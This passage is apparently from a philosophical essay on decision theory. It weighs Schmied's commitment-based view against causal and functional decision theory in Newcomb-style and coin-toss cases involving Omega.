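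Schmied wants a stronger commitment than this. He criticizes theories that rely on plans or dispositions because they fail when Omega uses a fact that was already settled when the agent formed its plans, but that the agent hadn't considered. He wants the agent to work out in each situation which commitment it would have been right to make. But an agent that already knows the fact can't justify this stronger commitment by its expected benefits. It has to assume that the earlier standpoint has authority, and commitment theory was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

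Schmied argues that for people, it makes no difference whether we commit now or had been committed all along, because nobody has been predicting us closely enough. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't apply to a program whose original code others have kept, or to an agent that has just seen the coin land heads.

Another reader of the proposal, who has written academic papers on functional decision theory, thinks that CDT and functional decision theory are both right because CDT evaluates which act is rational and functional decision theory evaluates which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm may not produce the best act, although people naturally expect it to. The reader compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging moral rules by theirs, where following the best rule sometimes means not doing the best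 act.

Schmied himself doubts that the new framing succeeds. He thinks that anyone who tries to justify taking the bomb will eventually have to face questions about alternative realities and whether a choice can affect the past.

If an agent bound itself to pay before the coin toss, the two sides can agree that binding was wise and that the agent will now pay, so they may disagree only about whether to call the payment rational. An agent that had no chance to bind itself still has to decide whether to pay when Omega asks. It can accept that the best algorithm would pay and that the best act is to refuse, but it still needs a reason to follow one rather than the other.
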